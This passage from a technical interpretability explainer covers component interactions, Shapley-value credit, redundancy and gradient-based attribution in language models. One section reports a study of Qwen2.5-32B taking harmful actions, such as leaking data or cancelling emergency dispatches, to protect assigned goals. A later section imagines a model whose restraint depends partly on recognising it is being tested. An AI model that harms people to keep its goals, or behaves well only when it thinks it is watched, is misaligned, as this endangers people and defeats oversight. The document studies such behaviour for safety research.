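The greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes a year, shows how interactions of different signs can occur among just four components. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* described the early MLP layers as a chain in which each layer relies on the earlier ones, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. In a pure chain, every pair should have a negative excess, because removing an earlier layer takes away part of the later layer's input. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all six pairs, replacing outputs with averages:

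| Pair of MLP layers | Joint-removal excess |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.286 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.391 |
| 0 and 3 | −0.361 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.039 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.216 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.134 |

Four of the six pairs fit the chain. MLP 2 overlaps with both of its neighbours, so each of them matters more once MLP 2 is removed. The six pairwise values sum to −0.727, so removing all four layers at once would give a negative excess and hide the overlap, unless the three-way and four-way terms were large and positive.

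### Grouping components by role

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to group components that have the same role and treat each group as a single component. The name movers, backup name movers and negative name movers total 13 heads, which form 78 pairs and 8,192 subsets. Treated as three groups, they form only eight subsets, so testing every combination takes eight runs.

MacLeod and colleagues suggest a check that needs even fewer runs. The analyst removes each component of a set alone, then removes the whole set, and compares the joint damage with the sum of the individual damages. For ten heads, this takes twelve runs, including one with the model intact. A difference shows that some of the heads interact, but not which ones. If there is no difference, either the heads don't interact or their interactions cancel.

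Grouping works best when the members of a group interact with other components in the same way, as with the four S-inhibition heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of them with each of the nine heads that detect the repeated name, and all 36 pairs had a negative excess, between −0.004 and −0.503. We would expect this if the S-inhibition heads rely on information from those nine heads. The eight backup heads are a worse group, since two of them account for most of the group's excess with the name movers.

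People worked out these roles by hand, and few other circuits have been described in as much detail. To study an unfamiliar behaviour, an analyst needs a method that doesn't require knowing which components belong together.

### Removing random subsets

One alternative is to remove a different random subset in each run and fit a formula to the results. Each run then provides some information about every component. The formula has a term for each component and, if needed, for each pair:

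output ≈ baseline + sum of single terms + sum of pair terms.

With 64 components, there are 64 single terms and 2,016 pair terms, so ordinary regression would need at least 2,080 runs to estimate them all. If only a few terms matter, *sparse* regression can find them with far fewer runs by fitting the results with as few terms as possible. But the subsets have to vary enough, because if two heads are always absent together, there is no way to tell which of them caused the damage.

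Erramilli tested this approach on a constructed system with 64 components and four real effects: two single effects, one pair that mattered only in combination, and one pair that imitated redundancy. The sparse method needed 64 runs at a lower intervention strength and 72 at a higher one to find nearly all the real pairs and predict new interventions with an R² of at least 0.95. Testing each pair separately would have taken 2,016 runs. Formulas without pair terms stayed below an R² of 0.5 even with 256 runs, because more data cannot make up for the missing terms.

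This is a favourable case because Erramilli built the system with few effects and included all of them in the list of possible terms. A real model may satisfy neither condition. With added noise, the method could still identify the right pairs after its estimates of their size had become too poor for prediction.

Access to the model's gradients can reduce the work further. A single backward pass gives the effect of a small change in every component. A *Hessian-vector product* measures how those effects change as the activations move in a chosen direction, so each product gives a weighted sum of many pair interactions. In the constructed system, the gradient plus 12 of these products was enough at the lower strength, and the gradient plus 24 was enough at the higher one. But the system's output was exactly quadratic, so its curvature was the same everywhere. In a transformer, the curvature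 at the starting point may poorly predict the effect of removing a whole head.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Two methods apply the same idea to real language models. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for interactions between parts of a prompt, such as "never" and "fails" in "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately treat both words as positive, even though the positive meaning comes from their combination. Earlier interaction methods could handle about 20 words or sentences, while SPEX can handle about 1,000. It chooses which words to hide using an error-correcting code, a technique from communications engineering for recovering a message from a noisy signal. Here, the message is the list of words that interact.

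SPEX still needs many runs: about 20,000 for 100 words and interactions among up to five of them, though there are about 79 million possible combinations. Butler and colleagues reduced the number of runs about tenfold with ProxySPEX. They hide random subsets of the words, fit a large collection of small decision trees to the outputs, and extract the interactions from the trees. This works well if interactions are *hierarchical*, meaning that when three words interact strongly, pairs of them usually do too. In two tasks, over 80% of the smaller combinations that this pattern predicts were among the strongest interactions. The trees did much worse on an invented function whose interactions all involved five parts and no smaller groups.

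Both methods define an interaction slightly differently from the four-run test. For a pair, their measure is

¼ × average of (both − A only − B only + neither),

where the average covers every possible state of the other components. The four-run test measures the interaction with everything else intact, while SPEX and ProxySPEX measure it in models that are, on average, missing half of the components they test. This can be an advantage. With the three identical copies described earlier, random subsets sometimes remove two of the copies and so reveal that the third matters. It can also be a drawback, because an interaction that appears only in a badly damaged model may have little to do with normal operation.

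Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX on attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took three layers (96 heads) at a time and measured accuracy on history questions for 5,000 random subsets of the heads. They used the fitted formula to choose which heads to keep. The resulting models answered more of 111 unseen questions correctly than models whose heads were chosen with an additive formula or by picking the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in the last layers than in the first.

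Testing every pair of 96 heads would have taken 4,560 runs, so the random subsets didn't save any runs with this many heads, but they also cover groups larger than pairs. Because the experiment measured accuracy, some of the interactions could come from the measurement scale. The experiment is stronger evidence that interaction terms help decide which heads to prune than that the heads interact in the intact model.

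### When to add pair terms

A formula with more terms always fits its own data at least as well, so a better fit is not evidence of interactions. Erramilli proposes a stopping rule based on interventions that the analyst keeps out of the fitting:

1. Fit an additive formula to some of the interventions.
2. Test it on the others, at the strength that matters for the intended use.
3. If the errors share a pattern, try a simple correction, such as multiplying every effect by the same number.
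4. Add pair terms only if the remaining error is larger than the noise and the new terms reliably reduce it.

Multiplying all the gradient estimates by one fitted number can be enough to correct them. In a small transformer trained on artificial data, gradients overestimated the effects of large interventions, and this correction raised their average R² on unseen interventions from 0.818 to 0.960.

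A formula for the name-completion circuit needs pair terms. Erramilli removed 239 subsets of the circuit's name movers, backups and negative name movers, and tested each formula on subsets not used to fit it. The additive formula allowed for nonlinear effects within a group, so removing four backups could do more than twice the damage of removing two. But it assumed that each group's effect didn't depend on the others.

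| Formula | Average error in margin | R² on unseen subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| With name movers × backups | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| With name movers × negative name movers | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| With backups × negative name movers | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| With all three pair terms | 0.236 | 0.907 |

The interaction term for name movers and negative name movers reduces the error by a third. The term for name movers and backups helps little, even though removing both groups together has a much larger effect than the sum of removing each alone. That interaction is strongest when both groups are almost entirely removed, and few of the tested subsets come close to this. The rule therefore depends on which interventions the analyst tests, and a large interaction may barely improve the average prediction if it appears in only a few of them.

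For refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, pair terms were unnecessary. Erramilli took eight directions in the model's activations, each from a different layer, that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Each intervention pushed the activations along some of these directions. Erramilli measured the effect by comparing the log-probabilities of four refusal openings with those of four compliant ones. After fitting the formulas at two intervention strengths, Erramilli tested them at a third, on 128 new interventions and 224 new prompts.

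The calibrated additive formula reached an R² of 0.983, and adding all 28 pair terms raised it only to 0.9835. The average error rose by 0.29%, with a confidence interval from a 3.56% increase to a 5.65% reduction. The experiment therefore gives no reason to add the pair terms, though it doesn't quite rule out the 5% reduction in error that Erramilli had decided in advance would be worthwhile.

These results don't show that larger models are more additive, because the GPT-2 experiment removed whole heads while the Qwen experiment added vectors. The reported errors also imply that the Qwen responses varied by only about 0.04, so the interventions may not have changed the model enough to reveal an interaction. The Qwen result covers only one set of directions and can't show that they correspond to separate mechanisms.

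### An additive account of harmful choices

Researchers can apply the same comparison of formulas to behaviour alone. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to choose between taking a harmful action to preserve a goal and refusing and losing the goal. They paired each of 14 goals, from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, with each of 18 harms, from leaking a meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch. For each of the 252 resulting conflicts, they measured the margin between the harmful answer and the refusal.

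They obtained the predictors separately. The model compared goals with goals and harms with harms, and Jaipersaud and Creager turned these comparisons into one importance score for each goal and one severity score for each harm. They then fitted

margin ≈ constant + a × goal importance − b × harm severity

to some of the conflicts and tested it on the rest.

| Formula | R² on unseen conflicts |
|---|---|
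| Goal score only | 0.234 |
| Harm score only | 0.302 |
| Both, additive | 0.558 |
| Both, with an interaction term | 0.592 |
| A free effect for each goal and harm, additive | 0.810 |
| The same, with an interaction term | 0.888 |

The additive formula explains over half of the variation with only three fitted numbers, and it does almost as well for a goal or harm that wasn't used to fit it (0.544 and 0.557). Giving each goal and harm its own effect improves the predictions much more than adding an interaction to the original scores does, so most of the variation that the scores don't explain is still additive.

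In the formula with free effects, however, adding the interaction raises R² by 0.078, about two-fifths of the variation that the additive version left unexplained. A goal's effect depends somewhat on which harm the model would have to commit, but the importance and severity scores capture little of that dependence.

Fictional context had a similarly simple effect. When Jaipersaud and Creager placed 94 of the conflicts in short stories, the margins moved towards refusal by a roughly constant amount. The fitted line was

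margin in context = −7.53 + 1.10 × original margin.

A slope of exactly 1 would mean that the context only added to the margin. Individual conflicts still fell off the line, and the rank correlation between the two sets of margins was 0.69.

These findings describe behaviour and don't identify the components that produce it. One mechanism could weigh both the goal and the harm, or many interacting mechanisms could produce a nearly additive result. The additive formula also describes only a choice between two one-token answers. In a simulated mailbox, where the model had to find the relevant facts itself, it took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs, and in 84% it neither took the action nor refused.

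## Stating how much each mechanism contributed

A statement such as "the name movers cause 60% of this behaviour" has a single meaning only if the name movers have the same effect whatever the rest of the model is doing. In GPT-2 small they don't. When Erramilli removed the name movers and their backups together, the margin fell by 1.869, far more than the two separate losses combined. There are at least three defensible ways to divide that joint loss:

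| Method | Name movers | Backups | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the group while the other is working | 0.463 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
| Add the group back while the other is absent | 1.519 | 1.406 | 2.925 |
| Shapley value, the average of the two | 0.991 | 0.878 | 1.869 |

The name movers account for 25% of the joint loss when each group is removed separately, 81% when each group is added back to a model that lacks the other, and 53% by the Shapley value. Separate removals leave 1.056 of the loss unassigned, because that part appears only when both groups are removed. Adding each group back counts the same 1.056 twice. The Shapley value gives half of it to each group, so the credits sum to the joint loss. However, it credits the name movers with 0.991, and neither removing them alone nor adding them back changes the margin by that amount.

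Which figure is useful depends on the decision. If only the name movers fail, the effect is 0.463, and the Shapley value is more than twice that. If the backups have already failed, the effect of losing the name movers too is 1.519, and the Shapley value is about a third too low.

### How the Shapley value divides credit

Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a model, the analyst starts with all the mechanisms under study absent, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one raises the margin when it arrives. A mechanism's Shapley value is its average over every possible order:

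φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of mechanisms, S is any set of mechanisms that leaves out mechanism i, and v(S) is how much the margin rises when only the mechanisms in S are present. The sum covers every such S. The fraction is the share of orders in which the members of S arrive before i and the rest arrive after it. Two mechanisms have only two orders, so the name movers get the average of 1.519 (arriving first) and 0.463 (arriving second).

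*TopoSHAP* (2026) lists four properties that together single out this rule:

- The credits sum to the total effect.
- Two mechanisms that add the same amount to every set get the same credit.
- A mechanism that never adds anything gets no credit.
- Credits add across output measures. As a result, averaging the credits over many prompts gives the same answer as dividing up the average margin.

Separate removals lack the first property, and the errors can be large. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) compared the two approaches on reusable instructions for AI agents, including test cases with known interactions. Removing one instruction at a time gave no credit to a pair in which either instruction was enough, and counted the benefit twice for a pair that worked only when both were present. On real instructions, the separate effects often summed to several times the actual gain, or had the wrong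 sign. The Shapley-based estimates summed to nearly the actual gain.

The main practical problem is the amount of computation, because an exact calculation requires testing every subset of the mechanisms. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) therefore used an approximation based on pairs to score all 704 attention heads of TinyLlama on 500 maths problems. The most important heads were mostly in layers 8 to 16. But a calculation that ignores interactions among three or more mechanisms can be badly wrong. If three identical mechanisms can each produce the behaviour alone, it gives each of them zero credit, whereas the exact Shapley value gives each a third.

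### What a single credit hides

The most common criticism of Shapley values is that very different arrangements can produce the same credits:

| Pair of mechanisms | Margin with neither, one, both | Loss from removing one | Gain from one alone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither works without the other | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Effects add | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

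*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the case in the top row to prove that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy. An analyst who knows only that a mechanism's credit is 0.5 can't tell whether removing that mechanism will destroy the behaviour or leave it intact.

Equal credits can also hide unequal effects within one system. *Shapley Sets* (2023) considers the function X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃, where each input has an average of 0 and a value of 1 in the case being explained. The output is 3, and each input gets a credit of 1. But setting X₁ to its average of 0 lowers the output by 1, while setting either X₂ or X₃ to 0 lowers it by 2, because the product becomes 0. The paper recommends giving X₂ and X₃ joint credit.

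The credits also depend on what the analyst counts as a separate mechanism. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) showed this for a model's inputs. Adding an exact duplicate of one input changed the credits, even though the model behaved identically on all realistic data. The same happens with components. If A and B are each enough for a behaviour, each gets half the credit. If the analyst then divides B into two heads, each of which is also enough, A's credit drops from a half to a third.

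The name-completion circuit provides a real example. A group's Shapley value equals its own removal cost, plus half of each joint-removal excess that involves it, plus a third of each three-way term. Using Erramilli's averages over eight kinds of sentence, the name movers' credit is

0.304 + 1.080/2 = 0.844

when the backups are the only other group on the list. Adding the negative name movers to the list raises it to

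0.304 + 1.080/2 + 1.830/2 + 0.319/3 = 1.865.

The name movers' credit more than doubles, although nothing in the model has changed.

One proposed remedy is to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Kumar and colleagues object that the credits then depend on how much of the causal structure the analyst already knows. The remedy can also produce odd results in a circuit. S-inhibition heads act before name movers but have almost no effect on the margin on their own, so adding them first would give the name movers nearly all the credit for the two groups' combined effect.

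### Adding interactions to the credits

Defenders of Shapley values can accept most of this and report interactions as well. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) acknowledges that individual credits can't show overlap or reinforcement, and recommends *n-Shapley values*, which include interactions among up to n members. For the name movers and backups, the full version gives individual values of 1.519 and 1.406 and an interaction of −1.056. These sum to 1.869 and are enough to reconstruct the results of all four runs of the removal test.

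With more mechanisms, analysts usually have to measure interactions only between pairs. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) did so for language models because measuring everything that the individual credits miss would have taken too much computation. It calculated an interaction for each unit of the output, then took the length of the resulting vector. This length measures how strongly two parts of the input interact, but not whether they overlap or reinforce each other.

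*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* proves that signed pair scores also have limits, using a function of three yes-or-no inputs that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are "yes". You need all three inputs to know anything about the output. Some standard pair scores are zero for every pair here, so they miss the interaction. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as scores of +1/4 or −1/4, which wrongly suggests that the pairs interact. The proof covers only this function and doesn't rule out useful pair scores elsewhere.

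The paper's alternative is a profile for each component, based on how much it helps in every combination of the others:

- Uniqueness is the smallest gain from adding the component.
- Redundancy is its gain when all the others are absent, minus the smallest gain.
- Synergy is its largest gain, minus its gain when all the others are absent.

The three parts sum to the largest gain. In the three-input example, each input has zero uniqueness, zero redundancy and positive synergy, as it should.

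The paper also calculated profiles for ten heads of the name-completion circuit, running all 1,024 combinations of them. The smallest and largest gains in margin show how widely a head's contribution can vary:

| Head | Role | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.271 | +0.534 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.214 | +0.192 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.245 | +0.783 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | +0.320 | +1.815 |
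| 5.5 | Induction | +0.222 | +1.509 |

The S-inhibition and induction heads helped in every combination, but each name mover head did harm in at least one. A single figure for any of these heads would not show that difference.

The profile still doesn't identify the cause. The paper interprets head 9.6's negative minimum as a sign of backup behaviour, but 9.6 is one of the main name movers, and the value shows only that adding it to some combination of heads lowered the margin. Extremes can also occur when most of the circuit is missing, and such cases may reveal little about how the model normally works. An analyst should therefore state which heads were absent when each extreme occurred.

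### When each cause looks unnecessary

The pair in which either mechanism suffices is a case of *overdetermination*, like the two rocks that hit the bottle together. Mueller distinguishes this from *preemption*, in which one cause prevents another from having its effect. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, Billy's rock does nothing, though it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

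The two need different searches. With preemption, an analyst can remove the active mechanism and search for backups. This works only if the analyst can find the active mechanism, and a removal test would miss it if the backup were perfect. Wang and colleagues could find the name movers in GPT-2 small because the backups are imperfect and the name movers write directly to the output.

Overdetermination offers no such starting point, because removing either cause alone changes nothing. Mueller suggests searching over sets of components, and also activating components on prompts where they are normally inactive. If activating a component produces the behaviour, it is a candidate cause even if removing it had no effect. Varied prompts also help. In Mueller's example, a detector for geographical terms and a detector for political terms both promote country names. They may look interchangeable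 on a narrow set of questions, but a prompt about rivers should activate only the geographical one.

Mueller also answers the objection that missing a few causes is acceptable. Models may encode some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, so removing mechanisms one at a time could consistently miss the same kinds. Effects in neural networks come in degrees, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because researchers usually apply a cut-off and discard everything below it.

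Published results sometimes use "redundancy" for something other than overdetermination. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed features in groups of three from a model of gene activity. In 94.1% of the significant cases, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which fits features that are steps in a chain better than features that are spare copies of each other. Removing a third feature usually changed little after the other two had gone, so the credit each feature gets depends on the order of removal.

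### Matching the claim to the experiment

An attribution can mean that a mechanism is necessary for a behaviour, that it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, or that it contributes some amount to it. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, when two mechanisms feed an OR gate, each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) matches noising to claims of necessity and denoising to claims of sufficiency. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a large gap between the noising and denoising results for name mover 9.9, which means that the head can do much more than it has to in the intact model.

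| Claim | Experiment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour needs A | Remove A from the working model | Whether A could produce the behaviour without the others |
| A is enough | Restore A in a corrupted run | Whether the working model relies on A |
| A contributes a given amount | Remove A and the other mechanisms separately and together, then state the rule for dividing credit | Whether another rule or list of mechanisms gives a different amount |
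| A plays no part | Remove A alone and with likely substitutes, and try activating it | Substitutes that nobody tested |

Sufficiency always depends on the background. Denoising a head keeps the rest of the network running and preserves whatever the two prompts have in common, so a successful result doesn't mean the head could do the task alone. Necessity depends on the background too, as the name movers and their backups show.

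### How gradients go wrong

Large models have too many components for analysts to patch each one. Chinchilla 70B, for example, has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. *Attribution patching* avoids this by using the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient.

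Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component. Each estimate is accurate only if the output changes at a constant rate between the clean activation and the corrupted one.

Kramár and colleagues studied two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One is *saturation*, where a tiny change has no effect even though a large one would. This may happen when an attention head already gives a token almost all its attention. Their correction recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the computation after them.

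In *cancellation*, a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers. For example, a component might add 1 to the margin directly while a later counterweight subtracts 0.95, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the counterweight's response by 5%, the estimated total is only 0.0025, and the component drops far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. When they block the counterweight's layer, the estimate shows the component's direct effect.

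They tested the corrections on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Blocking layers recovered three neurons that the original method had ranked much too low. Two of these had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as we would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its low rank must have had another cause.

Both corrections aim to predict the result of patching one component at a time, so even a perfect prediction could miss a pair of interchangeable mechanisms. Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the low-ranked components to calculate an upper limit on the effects they missed. That calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so it is least reliable where mechanisms overlap.

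*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* tries to estimate joint effects instead. It starts from a form of overdetermination inside a single attention head. If two tokens supply the same information, removing the head's attention to one of them moves most of that weight to the other. The gradient for the score that controls attention to token j is

s_j · Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k),

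where s_k is the attention weight on token k and g_k is how much the output would rise per unit of weight on it. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and g is 1 for the first two and 0 for the third. The gradient for either of the first two is only about 0.01, although removing attention to both would lower the output from 0.98 to 0.

The paper's method, GIM, flattens the attention weights during the backward pass. In this example, the third token's weight rises from 0.02 to about 0.09, so the gradient captures more of the effect of removing both useful tokens. GIM also freezes the normalisation scale and halves gradients where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied together. Otherwise, it would count that input's effect twice. For example, if the quantities are 4x and 5x and x is 3, their product is 180, but the unhalved gradient gives an estimate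 that setting x to 0 would lower the product by 360.

The researchers found overlapping attention scores in every input, using thresholds they chose, with averages between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. These cases come close, though they involve single attention scores and not whole mechanisms.

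On a benchmark of how strongly selected circuits reproduce a model's behaviour, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the next-best method that had results on every task. The two methods scored about the same on a second measure. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit can leave out components that oppose the answer, so the scores are not shares of credit. GIM assumes that all overlapping attention scores will change together. According to the paper, this assumption is right for some interventions and wrong for others.

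*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) studied small transformers with 20 components, trained either to reverse or to sort short lists of numbers. Ye ranked the components by the size of the gradient on their weights, a simpler measure than attribution patching, and compared this ranking with the accuracy lost by removing each one. The average rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting, and in one sorting model it was −0.18.

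Ye calls components "gradient bloats" if they have large gradients but seem unimportant when removed. In the sorting models, removing one bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing a model's bloats together lowered it by 43.8. In two models, removing them together reduced accuracy from over 70% to zero.

The paper describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict because it divides the joint loss by the average loss from one component, instead of by the sum of the separate losses. The sorting models had an average of 3.5 overvalued heads each. If the joint removals covered all of them, the separate losses would sum to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that. That is still a large excess, but accuracy is a poor scale for measuring its exact size.

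The joint removals suggest that single removals undervalue the bloats, whereas Ye concludes that gradients overvalue them. When Ye removed the top two bloats together from the sorting models, accuracy fell by 25.4 points. Removing the top two "hidden heroes", which have small gradients but large single-removal effects, lowered it by 13.9 points. The results varied widely between models, but they don't support treating the bloats as unimportant. A disagreement between gradients and single removals is a reason to test components together before deciding which measure is wrong.

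### What this means for safety claims

The same problems arise when researchers suppress an internal representation and credit it with a model's good or bad behaviour. Suppose a direction in the activations seems to represent "this is a test", and suppressing it raises the rate of harmful actions from 1% to 9%. If suppressing random directions of the same strength has no such effect, that is good evidence that this direction helps reduce harmful actions on the prompts tested.

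The experiment would not show that recognising tests accounts for eight-ninths of anything, that the direction represents only that idea, or that recognising a test would be enough by itself to restrain the model. The result also depends on the strength of the suppression, because subtracting too much of a direction creates an opposite signal instead of removing the original one.

A null result can be more misleading. Imagine that a second direction represents "this would cause harm", and that the laboratory measures harmful actions in four conditions:

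| Representation suppressed | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| "This is a test" | 2% |
| "This would cause harm" | 3% |
| Both | 60% |

The other rows show that recognising a test is enough to keep harmful actions at 3% when the model's concern about harm is missing. With only the top two rows, the laboratory might report that the model's good behaviour has nothing to do with recognising tests. The credit for test recognition is 0 percentage points if the concern about harm is working and 57 if it isn't, with a Shapley value of 28.5. The overlap between the two remains large in log-odds, so it isn't just an effect of using percentages. Fewer prompts look like tests in deployment, so the model might have to rely on its concern about harm alone, and the laboratory would need to know how reliable that is.

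Erramilli's additive formula for refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct can predict the result of adjusting refusals within the tested range. It doesn't show that the model needs the directions in the formula to refuse, or that suppressing all of them would leave it no other way to refuse.

### What an attribution should report

A good attribution describes an experiment precisely enough for someone else to predict its result. For example, a report could state that "replacing the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 with their averages, on 128 pairs of names in one sentence template, lowered the margin by 0.463 with the eight backups working and by 1.519 with the backups removed." The shorter claim that "the name movers contribute 53%" leaves out how the outputs were changed, which inputs were used, and whether the backups were working.

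The report should include:

- the components, how the analyst grouped them, and which other mechanisms were on the list when dividing credit
- the replacement value, or the direction and strength of any suppression
- the output measure, with its value in every run
- the prompts, including any corrupted ones, and how much the results vary between them
- the joint removals, with the reason for choosing each combination
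- the range of credit, from the smallest to the largest effect, with the state of the other mechanisms at each end and the rule behind any average
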